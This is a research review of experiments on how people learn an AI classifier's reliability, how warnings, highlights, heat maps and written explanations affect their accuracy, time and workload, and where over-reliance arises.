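Strickland and colleagues compared seven accounts of how people learn a system's reliability, plus a baseline in which estimates never change. In one account, people weigh all their experience equally, so after 40 vessels at 90 per cent reliability and 40 at 50 per cent, they would estimate 70 per cent. This account fitted the data badly because it gives the latest recommendation no special weight. In others, people recall one or a few past cases, or keep their estimate until the evidence against it is strong, then jump to a new one.

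The best account builds on a standard formula called the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The best-fitting version, the two-kernel delta rule, keeps two such estimates, a slow one with a low α and a fast one with a high α. People go by the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold. They then switch to the fast one, because a large gap suggests that the reliability has changed. The rule fitted best in seven of the eight conditions, and in the eighth as well once the researchers left out one unusual participant.

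In the group that started at 90 per cent reliability, the averages were 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 0.31 for the threshold. Suppose someone with these values begins with an estimate of 80 per cent, then sees two wrong recommendations and a right one.

| | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Estimate she gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% | 0 | 80% |
| After a wrong one | 78% | 52% | 26 | 78% |
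| After another wrong one | 75% | 34% | 41 | 34% |
| After a right one | 76% | 57% | 19 | 76% |

Two errors in a row briefly lower a checker's trust in the system, but a lasting change takes much longer. At a rate of 0.03, the slow estimate takes about 23 items to move halfway to a new reliability, and after 40 items it still has 30 per cent of the distance to go. The average slow rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 across the eight conditions. At 0.01, the estimate takes 69 items to move halfway.

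People differed a good deal. When reliability dipped only from 90 to 70 per cent, 47 per cent of those whose estimates clearly favoured one account fitted the baseline with no learning. Some of them may not have been trying. Ordinary checkers probably learn more slowly, because the conditions were otherwise nearly ideal for learning: the students had a single task, saw the right answer every time and had to think about reliability after every vessel.

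People's estimates of a system's reliability also don't fully determine whether they accept its advice. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, the original report of the second and third experiments, found that people were more likely to accept advice when they thought the automation was more reliable than they were. After a period of low reliability, however, their estimates and their acceptance of advice diverged.

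### Learning without the right answers

A checker who gets no feedback learns only from the errors she notices. Let p be the reliability, m the share of wrong labels she misses and f the share of right labels she wrongly changes. The share of labels that seem right to her is then

m + p × (1 − m − f)

If a checker misses 40 per cent of the errors and never changes a correct label, a classifier that is 90 per cent reliable seems 94 per cent reliable to her, and one that is 50 per cent reliable seems 70 per cent reliable. She sees a difference of 24 points instead of 40, however many labels she checks.

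This may help to explain a surprising result in *Bias in the Loop*. In that experiment, 2,784 crowdworkers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Each person saw ten tables. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, and four of the other seven were wrong for everyone. Half had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the rest only had to mark it as incorrect. Half could also win a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 pay, by being among the most accurate 10 per cent. The table shows the effects on the last seven figures.

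| Condition | Figures rejected | Wrong figures accepted | Right figures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three figures wrong instead of right | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Right value required | Fewer | More | Fewer |
| Bonus on offer | No meaningful change | No meaningful change | No meaningful change |

Three errors at the start made no lasting difference. The researchers suggest that people either had firm beliefs about AI already or judged each figure afresh. Beliefs clearly mattered, since people with a favourable view of AI accepted more of the wrong figures. But some people may have missed the first three errors, and so had nothing to react to. Alarm like that in the vessel example would also have faded within a few items. The researchers could not have detected such a short-lived effect, because they averaged over all seven later figures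 and their software had not recorded the order in which people saw them.

Many of the errors were hard to recognise. People caught 82 per cent of the figures with wrong digits but only 31 per cent of those that broke the rules about which emissions count. Overall, they judged about two thirds of the seven figures correctly. Rejecting all seven would have scored 57 per cent. The difficulty of recognising errors may also explain why the bonus had no effect, since offering people more money doesn't help them apply a rule they don't understand.

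When people had to enter the right value to reject a figure, they rejected fewer wrong figures, but also fewer right ones. The researchers interpreted the effect as people avoiding work, but that explains only part of it. Someone who has to enter the right value must look for it in the table, and may find that the AI was right. The two changes roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68 per cent with the requirement and 66 per cent without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics and the time they took.

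People spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), probably because reading the table took most of their time. The average for wrong figures also includes those that people accepted and those they rejected with a single click. A table's position in the sequence made far more difference. The first three tables took an average of 71 seconds each, and the rest took 48. The same three tables always came first, so practice may not explain the whole gap. But an experimenter who always put the unreliable block first could easily mistake a gap like this for an effect of reliability.

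### Stating the error rate in advance

An employer could tell checkers how reliable the classifier is, so that they don't have to learn this as they work. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether the wording matters. They asked 175 students to label images of tissue samples positive or negative, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. The first 60 samples were shown with an AI's label, which was wrong on the 10 samples with 40 per cent dark cells. The students then judged another 25 samples without the AI.

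Before they started, one group read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and another read that 80 per cent were correct. The third group read nothing about accuracy. The table shows how often each group misjudged the samples with 40 per cent dark cells, and what they thought the AI's error rate was. The AI's true error rate was 16.7 per cent.

| What the students read | Misjudged with the AI on | Misjudged with the AI off | Estimated AI error rate |
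|---|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| 80% correct | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| Nothing | 29% | 19% | 22% |

Vicente and Matute split these samples into three blocks of five, the first two with the AI on and the last with it off. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In the second, the students who had read nothing made significantly more errors than they had in the first, and significantly more than those who had read "20% wrong". Their errors fell when the AI went off, and the groups no longer differed significantly. The other two groups' errors varied less across the blocks. Without a warning, people seem to have grown more trusting as they worked, which resembles the complacency of people who monitor automation.

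Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the error rate is better than stating the accuracy. The averages were better for the error rate, but the two wordings never differed significantly, so the experiment is stronger evidence for giving a warning than for any particular wording. Knowing a system's error rate was also not enough to catch its errors, since the students who had read no warning estimated the error rate most accurately but accepted the most wrong labels.

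A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes had mixed results. In a second experiment, with 198 people, those who read the warning misjudged 17 per cent of the samples that the AI got wrong, compared with about 30 per cent for those who did not. In a third, with 243 people, the figures were nearly the same, at 32 and 35 per cent. People who worked without the AI misjudged only 4 per cent of the same samples, so the wrong labels caused far more errors than the warning prevented.

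In the third experiment, the AI's influence also outlasted its use. After it was switched off, people who had used it without being warned still misjudged 24 per cent of these samples, compared with 6 per cent among people who had never used it. They had learned the AI's mistake as if it were a rule. Researchers who measure hand labelling after people have worked through a block of machine labels may therefore underestimate how well people do on their own, at least when the machine's errors follow a pattern.

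### Advice that gets worse partway through

Peters and Scharlau of Paderborn University studied what happens when a system deteriorates and then recovers (*Interacting with fallible AI*, 2025). Across four experiments, 131 people sorted geometric shapes into two types or decided whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They first worked alone, then in a second session received simulated AI advice on 216 items, in nine blocks of 24. The advice had a 90 per cent chance of being right in the first three blocks, then 75, 60 and 45 per cent in the next three, and 90 per cent again in the last three.

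People's sensitivity (d′) fell from 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4 while the advice was poor and returned to 2.0 when it improved, but their trust did not recover. They rated their trust after every second block and once at the end. It was clearly lower after the blocks at 60 and 45 per cent, and stayed low through 72 items of good advice. A reliability estimate updated at the slow rate of 0.03 would have closed nearly 90 per cent of the gap over those items. Trust is a broader attitude than an estimate of reliability, so it need not follow the same rule. However, Hutchinson and colleagues found a similar effect on reliability estimates, which were lower in a reliable phase if an unreliable phase had come before it.

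The first drop in accuracy, to 75 per cent, had no clear effect on trust. Peters and Scharlau think people need either many errors or long exposure before their trust shifts. But the trust rating after this drop covered both a block at 90 per cent and the block at 75 per cent. Together, the two blocks had about eight or nine errors in 48 items, so the test was not sensitive.

Half the participants were told to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI, but this did not help. They gained slightly less from correct advice than the others, and wrong advice hurt them about as much. A single instruction at the start may be too weak, and some people may have had no good way to tell which advice was wrong.

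Wrong labels might attract attention even when people can't say what is wrong with them. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) tested this with 49 students in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*. The students saw two shapes side by side with one label for both, and one shape usually flickered a fraction of a second before the other. They said which shape had flickered first, then whether the label was right for each. The researchers used the answers about flicker order to estimate how quickly the students took in what was on the screen and how they divided their attention.

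When one shape had a right label and the other a wrong one, people split their attention evenly between them, so a wrong label did not attract more attention, at least in this fast task. Processing was a little slower when both labels were wrong, at 106 flickers a second compared with 112, but the evidence for a difference was weak, and it had no relation to how well people judged the labels afterwards. A checker has to compare the label with the item before she can learn from the error.

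### What a workload rating picks up

None of these experiments asked people to rate their workload, but they suggest why ratings may not follow a block's true reliability. When reliability changes, the work of fixing labels changes immediately, but the strain of distrusting them depends on how reliable the checker thinks the system is, which changes more slowly.

Suppose a checker correctly believes that a classifier is 90 per cent reliable, then starts a block in which it is only 50 per cent reliable. At the slow learning rate of 0.03, her slow estimate averages 73 per cent over the first 40 items and 58 per cent over 160. Runs of errors would push her belief lower at times, while missing some of the errors would keep it higher. After a block of five items, like those in Chu and colleagues' experiment with doctors, her slow estimate would have moved only 14 per cent of the way from 90 to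 50. That may be one reason why the doctors did not rate their workload higher when the AI was less reliable, although they took longer over each patient.

Varying the order of blocks between people solves only part of this problem. Suppose people check two blocks of 40 items, one with a system reliability of 90 per cent and one with 50 per cent, and begin the first with an accurate belief about its reliability. If they start with the reliable block, their belief averages 90 per cent in the first block and 73 in the second. If they start with the unreliable one, the averages are 50 and then 67 per cent. In both orders, beliefs differ by only about 17 points between blocks, although the true difference is 40. Averaging the two orders keeps practice from favouring one block, but the difference in belief is still about 23 points too small. The trust ratings in Paderborn suggest that unreliable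 blocks also affect people for longer than reliable ones do. If so, the two orders will distort beliefs by different amounts, and researchers should report them separately.

A run of 40 unrated items before each block, with feedback on each item, would raise the felt difference in this example to about 33 points. Telling people the classifier's reliability is quicker, but they may not act on it. Researchers can also ask people to estimate the reliability each time they rate their workload. If the estimates hardly differ between two blocks, similar workload ratings are weak evidence of how people would feel about a classifier they knew to be unreliable.

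Effort that people avoid is harder to detect. If correcting a label is laborious, some checkers will let doubtful labels pass, and a block with many errors may then feel no more demanding than one with few. If workload ratings stayed flat while the share of missed errors rose, that would suggest checkers were avoiding corrections, although they might also miss errors because they can't recognise them.

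People who leave more to the machine may not feel that their workload is lower. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators do several flight tasks at once, with automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Aviators scored better when they kept the automation on for longer, but they did not rate their workload any lower. They also followed more of its prompts when their workload was higher, so workload may be a cause of reliance as well as a result. The sample is small, and switching on an autopilot is not the same as letting a wrong label through. Repeating *Bias in the Loop* with a NASA-TLX workload questionnaire at the end would be a more direct test, because that study already varies the work per correction while keeping the errors the same.

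## Highlights that show where the evidence lies

A checker has to find the part of an item that shows whether its label is right, and in a crowded picture that search can take most of her time. A highlight marks the part that led the classifier to its label, so she can look there first. A confidence cue can only show her which items deserve a closer look. But highlights also introduce a new kind of error, since the classifier can label an item correctly and still mark the wrong place.

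### Faults in chocolate bars

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) studied right and wrong highlights in a simulated chocolate factory. Each picture showed a mould of 81 bars, and in two thirds of the pictures one bar had a tiny fault. A message first gave the AI's verdict, "faulty" or "okay", for 1.5 seconds. People then had 5 seconds to inspect the mould and press a key to give their own verdict. In one half of the experiment, people saw only the AI's verdict. In the other half, a red box also marked the suspected place whenever the verdict was "faulty".

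The researchers simulated the AI and fixed how often each outcome occurred.

| Outcome | Chocolate | AI's verdict | Red box | Share of moulds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Faulty | Faulty | On the fault | 47% |
| Misplaced highlight | Faulty | Faulty | On an intact place | 10% |
| Miss | Faulty | Okay | None | 10% |
| Correct rejection | Intact | Okay | None | 23% |
| False alarm | Intact | Faulty | On an intact place | 10% |

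The verdict was right for 80 per cent of the moulds, and 70 per cent of the boxes contained a fault. The researchers did not tell people either figure. In the half without boxes, the "misplaced highlight" moulds were ordinary correct detections, but Müller and colleagues kept them separate so that they could compare each misplaced box with the same kind of mould without a box.

The experiment ran twice, with 30 people each time. The mixed-fault experiment had 90 moulds per condition and six kinds of fault, from air bubbles, which people misjudged 4 per cent of the time, to fractures, which they misjudged 45 per cent of the time. The fracture experiment had 150 moulds per condition and used only fractures. Each cell in the table shows the average without boxes, then with them.

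| | Mixed faults: time | Mixed faults: errors | Fractures: time | Fractures: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 1.6 → 1.1 s | 19.3 → 5.0% | 3.2 → 1.2 s | 32.7 → 1.9% |
| Misplaced highlight | 1.6 → 1.7 s | 17.2 → 27.4% | 3.1 → 2.9 s | 29.3 → 54.1% |
| Miss | 1.6 → 1.5 s | 23.3 → 25.9% | 3.2 → 3.0 s | 43.1 → 50.9% |
| Correct rejection | 2.6 → 2.3 s | 1.9 → 1.1% | 3.7 → 3.5 s | 2.8 → 2.2% |
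| False alarm | 2.9 → 2.4 s | 7.9 → 8.1% | 4.1 → 3.1 s | 9.5 → 6.7% |
| All moulds | 1.9 → 1.6 s | 14.3 → 8.7% | 3.4 → 2.2 s | 24.3 → 12.5% |

A box on the fault spared people most of the searching. In the fracture experiment, people answered in well under half the time and hardly ever missed the fault. A box in the wrong place made people miss more faults, nearly twice as many in the fracture experiment. The other changes in errors were not significant.

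Overall, the boxes did more good than harm. Out of every 100 faulty moulds in the fracture experiment, people passed about 34 when shown no boxes and 17 when shown boxes. But about half of those 17 had a misplaced box, although only 15 per cent of all the faulty moulds did.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how accurate highlights need to be. When the AI rightly called a mould faulty, its box was on the fault 82 per cent of the time. If people's reactions to the boxes stayed the same, that share could fall to about 45 per cent before the boxes caused as many errors as they prevented. But people who saw more misplaced boxes would probably trust all boxes less, which would reduce both the benefit of correct boxes and the harm from misplaced ones.

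People in the mixed-fault experiment also checked some moulds without any AI help. They made fewer errors with the boxes than without help, but the verdict alone made no significant difference, so at least on this task, knowing where to look helped more than the verdict did.

### What an empty box does to the search

Misplaced boxes did not significantly change how long people took, but eye tracking showed that people searched less carefully than they did without a box. In the fracture experiment, they looked at the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds when the box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They spent much of the time saved inspecting the box.

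As a result, they looked at the fault on only 54 per cent of these moulds, down 21 percentage points from 75 per cent. Errors rose by 25 points, so most of the extra errors came from people who never looked at the fault, and few from people who looked at it but didn't recognise it.

A person who sees a fault inside the box can stop looking. If she sees none there, she tends to take that as a sign that the AI was wrong, and checks less of the mould before deciding that the chocolate is fine. This gets her to the right answer sooner if there really is no fault. On false alarms in the fracture experiment, people were a second faster with boxes than without them, and made no more errors.

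Searching less after an empty box was partly reasonable. A "faulty" verdict was right 85 per cent of the time, but if the box was empty, the chance of a fault dropped to 50 per cent, because misplaced boxes and false alarms were equally common. In Lijo's model, someone who knew these odds would search for less time but would have no reason to assume the mould was intact. Stopping early would be much safer in a factory where faults are rare. If 5 per cent of moulds were faulty and the AI still made each kind of error at the same rate, only about 3 per cent of moulds with an empty box would have a fault elsewhere.

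Müller and colleagues also suggest that people may not have realised that an AI can give a right verdict and a wrong explanation for it, or may have decided that a full search was too much work. A small fracture among 81 bars is harder to see than a dog in a photograph, which people would notice even if the highlight were on the grass.

Most people did some further searching after an empty box. Few gave up completely, and a few searched the mould at length. There was no sign that anyone simply accepted the AI's verdict, even though doing so would have given the right answer on every mould with a misplaced box.

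People also confirmed intact moulds slightly faster when they knew that the AI could draw boxes, perhaps because the absence of one reassured them. Such reassurance could have made them overlook faults that the AI had missed, but the increase in those errors was not significant. Müller and colleagues suggest that people had often found the fault before reassurance could make them stop looking. Some doubt remains, because those errors rose from 43 to 51 per cent in the fracture experiment.

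Highlights work unusually well for chocolate moulds because any irregularity is a fault and people can mostly recognise one by sight. Medical images are less clear-cut, and a highlight can make harmless tissue look suspicious. Müller and colleagues also describe research on mammograms in which marks on healthy tissue led readers to conclude that patients had no cancer when it was elsewhere. In another study, complete circles helped people find tumours inside them more than broken circles did, but made people worse at finding tumours outside them.

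Unlike the chocolate inspectors, many people who check image labels can easily see the object and only have to recognise it, so a box around a squirrel that the classifier has labelled "cat" saves them little time. Highlights should save more time on long messages, where the checker has to find the relevant sentence. But if the highlighted words mention a bill and the real complaint comes three paragraphs later, she may confirm "billing" without reading that far.

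### A place to look or a verdict to follow

In the chocolate factory experiments, the boxes always came with a verdict, so the results can't show how well a highlight works by itself. *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability* (Liechty, 2019) tested the two kinds of help separately. Sixty people looked for a knife in X-ray pictures of luggage. Half the pictures contained one, and each picture stayed on screen for 0.25 to 3 seconds.

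Each participant judged 200 bags without help, 200 with a yellow circle and 200 with a coloured frame. The circle marked the place most likely to contain a knife. It appeared on every bag, in a random place if there was no knife, so its presence did not indicate whether there was one. A red frame meant stop the bag, and a green frame meant pass it. Both aids were 90 per cent reliable for half the participants and 60 per cent reliable for the rest. The circle's reliability was the share of knives it surrounded. Liechty told participants how reliable the aids were and, after each bag, whether they had judged it correctly.

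At 90 per cent reliability, both aids made people better at telling bags with a knife from bags without one, with no clear difference between the two. Liechty also estimated people's accuracy with unlimited viewing time. If errors were evenly balanced, they would be right on about 88 per cent of bags without help, 90 per cent with the frame and 93 per cent with the circle. Only the circle was clearly better than no help. Someone who followed the frame without looking at the bag would also have been right 90 per cent of the time, so people using the frame gained almost nothing from searching the bag themselves.

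At 60 per cent reliability, neither aid made a clear difference. The circle, which pointed to the evidence, had lost at least as much of its value as the frame, which gave a decision.

Earlier research had suggested otherwise. Liechty cites a 2013 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, in which failures did more harm when automation made decisions for people than when it only supplied information. In an older experiment on identifying aircraft, people likewise coped better when a system wrongly described an aircraft as friend or foe than when it wrongly told them to fire or hold fire.

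The difference may be partly because Liechty's participants could see the bag and the verdict together and check one against the other. In an earlier luggage experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, a marked location helped more than a verdict, but the verdict appeared only after the picture had gone. The circle in Liechty's experiment also could not narrow the search much, because it was about half as wide as the picture and the knife was always fairly near the middle, where people may have learned to look anyway.

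The response times are less informative because they seem to cover only the decision after the picture had disappeared, not the search itself. People answered fastest with the reliable frame and were slower with the unreliable one.

Older military research suggests that lower reliability can reduce both the harm and the benefit of highlights. Yeh and Wickens, in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), asked 16 military personnel to pilot an uncrewed aircraft while searching the terrain for camouflaged targets. A cue pointed out some of the targets and was right either 100 or 75 per cent of the time. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that cues helped people find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. When an unexpected target appeared together with a cued object, people noticed it more often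 if the cues were only partly reliable.

The design of a cue can also affect how much people rely on it. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), Warden and colleagues studied 56 people searching with imperfect cues in an augmented-reality headset. Müller and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the most effective cues also carry the greatest risk of over-reliance. Making a highlight more prominent will therefore probably help people find what it marks but cause them to miss more of what it leaves unmarked.

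### Marks left by other checkers

None of the experiments on chocolate or luggage reports workload ratings. A 2011 experiment used the NASA-TLX, but it tested a different kind of pointer, one that showed people where earlier checkers had found mistakes. Shinsel, Kulesza and colleagues, in *Mini-Crowdsourcing End-User Assessment of Intelligent Assistants*, asked 48 students to find a classifier's errors in sets of almost 200 messages. The classifier sorted messages into four topics (computers, religion, cars and motorcycles) and was 85 to 88 per cent accurate. Students had 10 minutes per set, or about 3 seconds per message.

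Each student worked once alone and three times with ticks and crosses from 1, 6 or 11 earlier checkers shown beside the messages. The total errors found include those the earlier checkers had marked and those the software inferred from similar messages.

| Earlier checkers | Errors the student found | Errors found in total | Errors left | Frustration (out of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 12.7 | 15.8 | 7.4 |
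| 1 | 10.3 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 10.7 | 21.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 11 | 12.1 | 24.1 | 4.1 | 5.3 |

Students found about the same number of errors themselves however many marks they saw, but they were less frustrated with marks from 6 or 11 people than when they worked alone. The evidence for this difference is weak, because a test across all four conditions was not significant (p = 0.122). Shinsel and colleagues report only the frustration scale, so it is unclear whether the marks also reduced mental demand or effort. Because the classifier's accuracy hardly varied, the experiment can't show how reliability affects workload.

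Shinsel and colleagues think students may have felt less frustrated because they belonged to a group that was doing well. Reviewing someone else's judgement may also be less frustrating than starting from nothing. With 11 earlier checkers, 87 per cent of the messages that students tested already had a mark.

The earlier checkers' marks could mislead, as highlights could. Six earlier checkers put ticks beside an average of 8.2 wrong labels, compared with 3.1 for a single checker and 6.9 for eleven. Six people covered many more messages than one, but seldom judged the same message often enough for correct judgments to outvote a mistaken one. Students did not follow the marks blindly, and they spent more of their time on messages that already had a mark when there were more earlier checkers. Some students sorted the list to put the classifier's least confident labels first, which helped about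 as much as moving up to the next larger group of earlier checkers.

### Heat maps from real classifiers

The boxes, circles and cues in most of these experiments came from researchers who knew where the target was. Highlights from a real image classifier are usually saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most influenced its decision. The most common method, Grad-CAM, takes the grids of features that a neural network detects in a picture, multiplies each grid by how strongly it affects the chosen label, and adds the results. The areas with the highest totals appear as hot spots. Different methods can produce very different maps for the same classifier, so highlights can be misplaced even when the label is right.

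*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of people who used such maps. Forty-seven compared showing the maps with showing no explanation. Of these, 26 found a benefit in at least one comparison, 14 found harm and 33 found no effect. The numbers add up to more than 47 because many studies had mixed results.

The method used to produce the maps made surprisingly little difference, and the task people did with them mattered more. In about half the studies, people answered questions about the AI, such as what it would predict or whether it was right, and the maps usually helped only when the AI was wrong. In most of the other studies, people classified the image themselves. The maps helped less often in these studies, and usually only when the AI was right.

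The chocolate experiments suggest why. A hot spot on the background is very useful to someone checking whether a classifier is working properly, but it makes someone trying to identify what is in the picture spend time looking in the wrong place. Label checkers do both jobs, so a map might help them notice an error without helping them correct it.

The review is much less informative about time and workload. Only 10 of the 68 studies measured how long people took, and Müller left out subjective ratings. About half the studies reported no statistical analysis of people's performance. Most participants were members of the public looking at everyday objects, which they could probably recognise without help.

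*Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality* (Cho, Do and colleagues, 2025) adds workload ratings for a Grad-CAM heat map. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, people checked how well X-ray images of a pelvis were aligned with a three-dimensional scan, and had to reject any alignment that was off by 2 millimetres or more. The explanation combined the heat map with an indication of whether the AI was certain, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the map.

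Only five people took part, all with engineering backgrounds, and each judged 12 alignments per condition. Accuracy was 71 per cent with the AI's verdict alone and 68 per cent with an explanation as well, a gap that could come from a single answer. Cho and colleagues used equal numbers of four kinds of case, then weighted the results by how common each kind was. Cases where the AI rightly rejected an alignment received 53 per cent of the weight. If they made up a quarter of the tasks, there were only 15 such judgements in each condition, and changing one would move the average by 3.6 points.

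The workload ratings have the same limitation, but they are relevant to reliability. Half of the AI's verdicts in the test were wrong, yet people gave most NASA-TLX items lower ratings with the AI than without it, although physical demand was slightly higher. Without the AI, people did little better than guessing, so even an unreliable verdict may have made the judgement feel easier. They trusted the AI more when they saw explanations. On its own, the AI was right 76 per cent of the time, more often than people who had its help.

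## Explanations that take time to read

A written explanation takes longer to take in than a red box, which people can see at a glance. Reading the explanation may save the checker a longer search through the item, or it may add time to a search she still has to make. Experimental results differ on which happens more often, and when checkers do save time, they sometimes miss more errors.

### Source passages or a second opinion

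In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each article came with five answers, such as the study's location and main finding. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. People only had to mark each answer correct or incorrect, so their times don't include fixing errors.

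A third of the participants got the full article, another third got the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the rest got a language model's explanation of the answer. At the end, everyone rated their workload from 0 to 20 on four of the six NASA-TLX scales (mental demand, performance, effort and frustration). The table's shares of wrong answers caught and right answers accepted are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

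| | Full article | Source passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Mean time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Workload (0–20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

Both kinds of support saved time and lowered workload by the equivalent of about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The explanation saved the most time, but people who had it accepted 60 per cent of the wrong answers. Out of every 100 answers, they accepted about 18 wrong ones, compared with 8 for people with the full article and 6 for people with the passages.

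Despite this difference, overall accuracy did not vary significantly between the groups. People with the explanation rejected hardly any right answers, which made up for many of the errors they missed. That balance depends on how many answers are wrong. If 90 per cent of the answers were right and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in this experiment, the explanation group would have the highest accuracy, at 92 per cent. If only 50 per cent were right, it would have the lowest, at 69 per cent. But the experiment tested only one level of reliability, and people might well behave differently at another.

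The instructions behind the explanations probably increased over-reliance. Irons and colleagues told people that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, they used the model that had produced the answers to write the explanations, and prompted it to justify those answers. It still sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, but the paper doesn't report how often. If it did so for about 40 per cent of the wrong answers, people may have just followed its explanations. They also couldn't check the explanations, because they couldn't open the article.

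The time saved is also somewhat uncertain, because the average covers only correct judgements. About 85 per cent of these were acceptances in the explanation group, compared with 71 per cent in the passage group. If both groups took 20 seconds to accept an answer and 40 seconds to reject one, the explanation group's average would still be nearly 3 seconds lower.

The kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy on short answers, such as a location. On lists and summaries, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with the explanation. People with the passages accepted fewer of these longer answers than people with the article, perhaps because the three paragraphs they saw did not contain everything in a summary, so they rejected what they couldn't confirm.

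### When reading pays for itself

Let v be the time a checker needs to check an item without an explanation, r the time she takes to read the explanation, and d the share of the checking that the explanation replaces. Her total time with the explanation is r + (1 − d) × v, so she saves time only if r is less than d × v.

A checker who reads four words a second takes 10 seconds to read a 40-word explanation. If she could check a short message in 6 seconds, the explanation would slow her down even if it replaced all the checking. If checking took 45 seconds, the explanation would save time as long as it replaced more than 22 per cent of the work. But if she also compares every claim in the explanation with the item, the share of checking it replaces, d, may be close to zero or even negative.

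A high d is not always good, because someone who believes the explanation without looking at the item also saves all of v. The explanation group in the answer-checking experiment had to do this. The passages were safer because they came from the article itself, but the search program could still leave out something important.

Studies in eye care show why it matters what explanations are compared with. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency and accuracy, and its title suggests that they can reduce efficiency. But in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025), six ophthalmologists screened retinal photographs for diabetic damage significantly faster with an AI's verdict and an explanation than with the verdict alone or no AI.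 The explanation added little to their overall accuracy, though it seems to have helped with mild cases.

In *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis* (2021), a study of a corneal infection, novice ophthalmologists spent more time per image with an AI's verdict than without one. Adding explanatory maps made them faster than with the verdict alone, but not significantly faster than without any AI. Someone who compared only the two AI conditions would see the time saved by the maps but not the time added by the verdict.

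Gesundheitsindustrie BW, a German health-industry portal, reports similar findings from research on dermatologists. Their eyes stopped at more places in difficult cases, which the researchers took as a sign of mental effort. In those cases, the effort was lower with an AI that explained its results than with one that did not. But fewer stops could also mean a less thorough search, as they did when chocolate inspectors found nothing inside a red box.

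### Four ways to explain a security alert

Security analysts have to decide quickly which of many automatic alerts indicate a real attack. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation on such alerts. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a background in IT security classified each alert as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive.

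One display showed the AI's confidence as a bar, and another gave its reasons in two or three plain sentences. A third gave a counterfactual, which states what change would alter the verdict. For example, the alert would have a lower priority if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats. For some alerts, people could also move sliders to try out other changes. The fourth display was a hybrid, with a confidence bar and reasons that people could open.

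| | Confidence bar | Plain-language reasons | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts classified correctly | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Mean time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| NASA-TLX workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |

People were fastest with plain-language reasons. Counterfactuals took the longest and created by far the highest workload, but people classified more alerts correctly with them than with the bar or the reasons alone. People were at least as accurate with the hybrid as with counterfactuals, and their workload was lower. This is a little surprising because the hybrid combined the two displays with the lowest accuracy on their own.

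People spent an average of 7.2 seconds inspecting each counterfactual, but their total time was only 2.8 seconds longer than with the confidence bar, which many only glanced at. The counterfactual may therefore have replaced some other work. It still raised workload by 21 points, so an explanation can replace part of the checking and leave people feeling that they worked harder.

The accuracy results are hard to reconcile with the size of the experiment. Each person judged only four alerts with each display, so an individual score could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. Chance alone should give these scores a standard deviation of about 22 points. With that standard deviation, the averages in the table would give a test statistic (F) of about 3, which is barely significant. Rajhans reports an F of 18.42, which implies a standard deviation of less than 9 points.

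The scatter could be that small if each display always came with the same four alerts and nearly everyone got the same ones wrong. But then the choice of alerts could explain the differences in accuracy. The percentages themselves are possible, since they correspond to 62, 68, 75 and 79 correct answers out of 96. People gave only seven more correct answers with counterfactuals than with plain-language reasons, which is weak evidence that counterfactuals helped.

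This check doesn't apply to the workload ratings, which didn't depend on getting a few alerts right or wrong. The higher workload with counterfactuals is also plausible, because people had to imagine a different alert as well as judge the real one. However, everyone worked with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether even the plain-language reasons saved effort.

Rajhans also uses "trust calibration" to mean a rating of how much people trusted the AI. Trust is calibrated only if it matches how often the AI is right, and the paper doesn't give the AI's accuracy. The hybrid's trust score of 77.9 out of 100 could therefore be too high, too low or about right.

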